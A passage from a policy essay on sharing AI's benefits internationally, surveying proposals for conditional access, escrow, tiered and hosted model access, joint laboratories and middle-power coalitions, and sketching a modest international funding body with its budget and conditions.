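An important design choice is who judges whether a recipient has met its conditions. If the giver judges, as the United States does with chips, it will share more readily because it can stop at once. But the recipient cannot be sure that it will lose access only for violations such as smuggling chips, and not for voting against the giver at the UN. A board of governments would be less one-sided, but rivals on the board would each protect their own partners. It would help if technical staff established and published the facts, such as how many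 chips were missing, before the governments voted.

Conditions can also be a form of coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state could restrict technology that other countries would otherwise have bought without conditions, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. They also cite the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for green projects under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Many of its technology transfers came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. A founding treaty could reduce both dangers by listing the permitted conditions and forbidding donors to add others.

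The body can suspend supplies to a recipient that breaks its promise, but a giver's broken promise is harder to remedy. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. To enforce such a guarantee, a country that lost access would need a remedy to claim, such as compensation, and an arbitrator whose ruling the giver would obey. A government that had cut off access for national security reasons probably wouldn't obey the ruling.

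Escrow avoids this difficulty because a third party already holds the money. The deposit can also be smaller than the full value of the promise. Suppose a power promises to run a health ministry's AI service for ten years at $10 million a year, and a replacement would cost $15 million. A $15 million deposit would protect the ministry from the worst effects of losing $100 million of support. The deposit should be in cash, because chips lose value in storage, and it should be held in a country whose courts the giver does not control.

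Money alone cannot keep a clinic running while engineers replace a lost AI service, so the ministry also needs a guaranteed backup, such as a tested open-weight model ready to run on local servers. Rivalry can help because a Chinese model can stand in for an American service.

Proposals for limiting AI development contain much stronger penalties than proposals for sharing its benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes schemes in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Governments might consider such a scheme if it could prevent a catastrophe, but it's hard to imagine the United States or China accepting one to guarantee that a country like Malawi gets its computing grant.

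### What published AI designs would ask of both powers

The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, whose authors include Wiaterek and Snoeij, is the proposal most directly concerned with combining access and safety. Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries need in place before they can benefit. The second and third pillars conflict to some extent, because training engineers and giving them computing power increases their ability to do harm as well as good.

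Tiered access could ease that conflict. A body could offer language datasets, courses and narrow applications to every eligible country, provide powerful general-purpose models only through supervised services, and share nothing that gives serious help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* examines a similar range of options, from building models domestically to controlled use of models others have deployed.

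The United States and China would have to agree on where each tier begins and apply the tiers to their own exports. If a Chinese company released openly what the United States had placed in the most restricted tier, the restriction would achieve little. Auditors could trace the money and count the chips, but they could not rule out that somebody had copied a dangerous model.

Other designs use sharing to persuade countries to accept safety rules. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering access only to countries that join agreements on reducing AI risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would begin talks immediately and set up an initial UN-convened agency by 2028.

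How much a country would have to be paid to cooperate depends on what it would give up. A country with no AI industry gives up almost nothing by accepting limits on frontier development, so a small grant might persuade it to join, but its joining would do little for safety. A country whose developers would lose $2 billion a year would need far more. If safety is the aim, the largest payments would therefore go to the countries that need help least.

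This kind of bargain also requires both powers to impose the same conditions. Otherwise, a country that one of them refused could turn to the other or download an open-weight model. Inspectors could check data centres in recipient countries fairly easily, but the two powers' own compliance would matter much more and be much harder to verify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that international agreements are difficult to enforce when tensions are high.

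Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty of shared principles with separate protocols for particular problems. Their possible protocols include one on access, one on global public goods and one on benefit sharing. But they would start with public safety, and that protocol could sort AI into four levels:

- Low-risk AI would need no international regulation.
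- Higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed.

A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A separate mechanism would settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually.

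Separate protocols would let governments settle easier questions without waiting for harder ones. They would also let a frontier AI state endorse sharing in principle and then reject the protocol that costs money. The United States did something similar on climate change when it ratified the 1992 framework convention but not the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions.

The order of the protocols also matters, because if safety comes first, poorer countries would have to accept limits before they knew what they would receive. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless access is part of the same bargain. For the United States and China, the joint laboratory would be the largest concession, because both would have to stop their own companies from doing the most advanced and dangerous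 work. Inspectors could watch one laboratory closely, but they would also have to detect secret training elsewhere.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research centre as the main institution, along with a global moratorium. The centre could begin with narrow systems for problems such as cancer, check that the results were safe to release, and share them with all signatories. The centre would face the same obstacle as the joint laboratory, since each power would have to trust that the other had no secret programme.

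The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would require less. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models for safety work, much as physicists share equipment at CERN. Both powers would have to let foreign scientists examine valuable models, though these could be slightly older. Ho and colleagues worry that the project might not get good enough access to models, or might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

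A joint centre for tuberculosis or crop disease would be easier still, because neither power would have to trust the other with anything dangerous. Each would contribute scientists, data and money, and anyone could check the published results. But the centre would do little to narrow the gap in frontier AI.

### Misuse and hosted access

Wider access to AI gives more people the chance to misuse it. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from misuse could outweigh the benefits of sharing. An engineered epidemic would spread across borders, and poorer countries would have the fewest resources to respond. This objection applies most strongly to openly releasing a model more capable than any the public can already download, because nobody could recall it.

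The objection that shared AI could be misused has less force against the kinds of AI that most recipients need first. A program that recognises diseased cassava leaves, for example, is of little use to a terrorist. For general-purpose models, the relevant measure is how much danger a particular release would add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs openness against this marginal risk and lists wider participation in evaluating and governing AI as an advantage of open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

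Hosted access is the best reply to the misuse objection when a model is well ahead of those already available. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or API. The provider can then refuse dangerous requests, limit how far customers modify the model and cut off anyone who abuses it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release as another middle course between fully open and fully closed models.

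This safer arrangement leaves recipients less independent. A foreign provider may be able to see what a ministry or hospital asks the model, and can change or withdraw the service. Local engineers also learn less from sending requests to a model than from running one. The provider's government can interfere too, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led AI project with allied countries. Members could use the project's model through a central service, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country to serve local users. The paper also argues that rich countries have a selfish reason to offer some access beyond the alliance, because misuse of AI in a poor country could endanger them, just as a biosafety failure there could.

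Licensed local hosts would give recipients more control over their records and some protection if the alliance broke down. But each copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. If every site had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen each year, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one site, about 8% with four and 33% with 20. Four regional hosts might therefore be a reasonable compromise. The United States would still be unlikely to place its newest model with any of them, because China might steal it, but might accept that risk for an older model.

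### What can start without a US–China bargain

Some useful sharing does not require the two powers to agree. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for public needs such as health and farming. These pose few risks of misuse and can build trust for larger schemes. Donors could pay for the applications with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody makes one that works. For example, they might promise $2 per user for the first 20 million users of a tuberculosis-screening tool that passes an accuracy test. They would owe at most $40 million, and nothing if every attempt failed.

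Infrastructure is more exposed to rivalry than it looks. The United States has spent years urging other governments not to buy network equipment from Huawei. Data centres can also compete with homes for electricity. Stauffacher therefore recommends financing power, internet connections, computing and skills together. Language datasets and screening tools avoid most of these disputes and cost much less, although people without internet access would still gain little from them directly.

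Middle powers and recipients could also build shared facilities themselves. Suppose ten countries each need 200 chips in their busiest month and 100 in the others. If each bought its own, they would need 2,000 chips in total. If no two had their busiest month at the same time, a shared cluster of 1,100 would be enough. The countries would still have to agree on where to put it and whose data could cross borders.

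Stauffacher favors adapting open models over training frontier ones. Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities, is a useful starting point because its developers published the data and training methods as well as the weights. Development banks could pay to maintain such models as public infrastructure, which would make recipients less dependent on Chinese companies continuing to release their models.

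India could lead a coalition of this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that India's national supercomputing programme offer computing credits, host multilingual models and train developers from partner countries. It recommends forming coalitions around shared needs, such as skills or reliable electricity, instead of geopolitical blocs. It also suggests patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, as some drug companies have done. Such pools would probably make less technology available in AI than in medicine, because much of a frontier model's value lies in weights and know-how that companies keep secret.

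A coalition of middle powers would be only partly independent. It would still need advanced chips, and US rules from November 2026 require a licence to export them to Brazil or Indonesia. India also has its own ambitions, so smaller members could end up replacing one dominant partner with another.

The United States and China could also keep separate clubs but use common technical rules. Stauffacher recommends shared methods for testing models, a common format for reporting incidents and standard documentation. These would help a ministry compare an American model with a Chinese one and switch if it lost access to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that competitors can cooperate on risk evaluations and some verification methods, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares data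 with China to prevent satellite collisions.

But technical rules can become another area of competition, because WAICO and the American export programme both aim to shape standards. A global body would do better to start with incident reports and tests in neglected languages than with rules that determine whose products governments may buy.

Stauffacher would add a small set of binding rules for the most dangerous systems, defined as models from any country that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and showed capabilities well beyond earlier ones. He models the rules on the common standards that governments agreed on after 2008 for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The Basel Committee set those standards, but its decisions have no legal force until governments adopt them, so the precedent supports voluntary cooperation better than a binding treaty.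 As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could also fall below the operations threshold, and Stauffacher accepts that experts would have to review the threshold regularly.

Britain hopes to bring both powers into an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The proposed Manchester Compact would rest on four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also be "a force for good, not harm", serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

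The fourth guardrail is the only one about beneficial use, and it covers what AI should be for but not who should get it. The announcement includes no fund, computing scheme or group of recipients. Its closest provision to sharing benefits is an offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries. This could be valuable to a government that wants to test a model before using it in hospitals, especially if the institute trained local staff to do the testing.

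Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Their participation is necessary for rules to keep frontier AI under control, but less necessary for help with testing or for medical applications, which Britain could fund with willing partners even if the wider compact failed.

### A modest body, worked through the six questions

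The following sketch combines the parts of these designs that need the least trust between the powers. The figures are illustrative.

**Membership.** Any state could join, and the body would start without the United States or China if necessary. Either could have a reserved seat, but only after ratifying the treaty. This would avoid the mistake made in the seabed regime, which reserved a seat for the United States before it had ratified.

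**Decisions.** Donors and recipients would vote in separate chambers on the rules and budget, with a majority needed in each. No single country would have a veto. An independent panel would approve projects.

**Funding.** Twenty governments would pledge an average of $10 million a year each for five years, or $200 million a year in total. No pledge would be binding until all twenty had signed. American or Chinese money would be welcome, but the pledges would not depend on it.

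**Allocation.** Low- and middle-income countries that host no frontier developer could receive support. The body would spend the money each year as follows:

| Purpose | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Language data, model tests and public-interest applications, free for anyone to use | $50 million |
| Six regional computing centres | $90 million |
| Connections, equipment and training in 60 countries | $60 million |

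Each centre would get $75 million over five years, a third of which would buy 625 chips at $40,000 each. The 60 countries would each receive an average of $1 million a year, and a formula based on the number of people offline would set each country's limit.

**Conditions.** Recipients would use the equipment for civilian purposes, keep it where it was installed and let the body's staff count it. The staff would also check the size and type of large computing jobs, but would not read data such as hospital records. Donors could not require recipients to use a particular cloud company or to vote with the donor at the UN.

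A centre of this size would pose little danger of a secret frontier programme. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, all 625 would complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is a fifth of the lower end of Stauffacher's threshold, but twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Altering an existing model for a harmful purpose takes much less computing, so staff would still need to check how people used the centre.

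**Broken promises.** Each donor would place an extra year's contribution in escrow when it joined. If five average donors left, the body would lose $50 million a year, but their deposits would cover the first year. A donor that stopped paying would also lose its vote. If a recipient diverted its chips, the body's staff would publish their findings and let the country respond before the body suspended further support. Every hosted service would need a tested open-weight substitute.

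Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to oppose this body on security grounds, but either could obstruct it. Washington could refuse to license chips for a centre in Brazil, and Beijing could limit downloads of new Chinese models. The centres could keep using the chips and models they already had, so these restrictions would weaken the body gradually.

The weakest point of this design is its reliance on donors. Twenty governments would each have to give $10 million a year to a body whose recipients could block its budget, even though they could not outvote anyone. Each government could instead spend that money on a programme that it controlled, that carried its name and that bought from its own companies.
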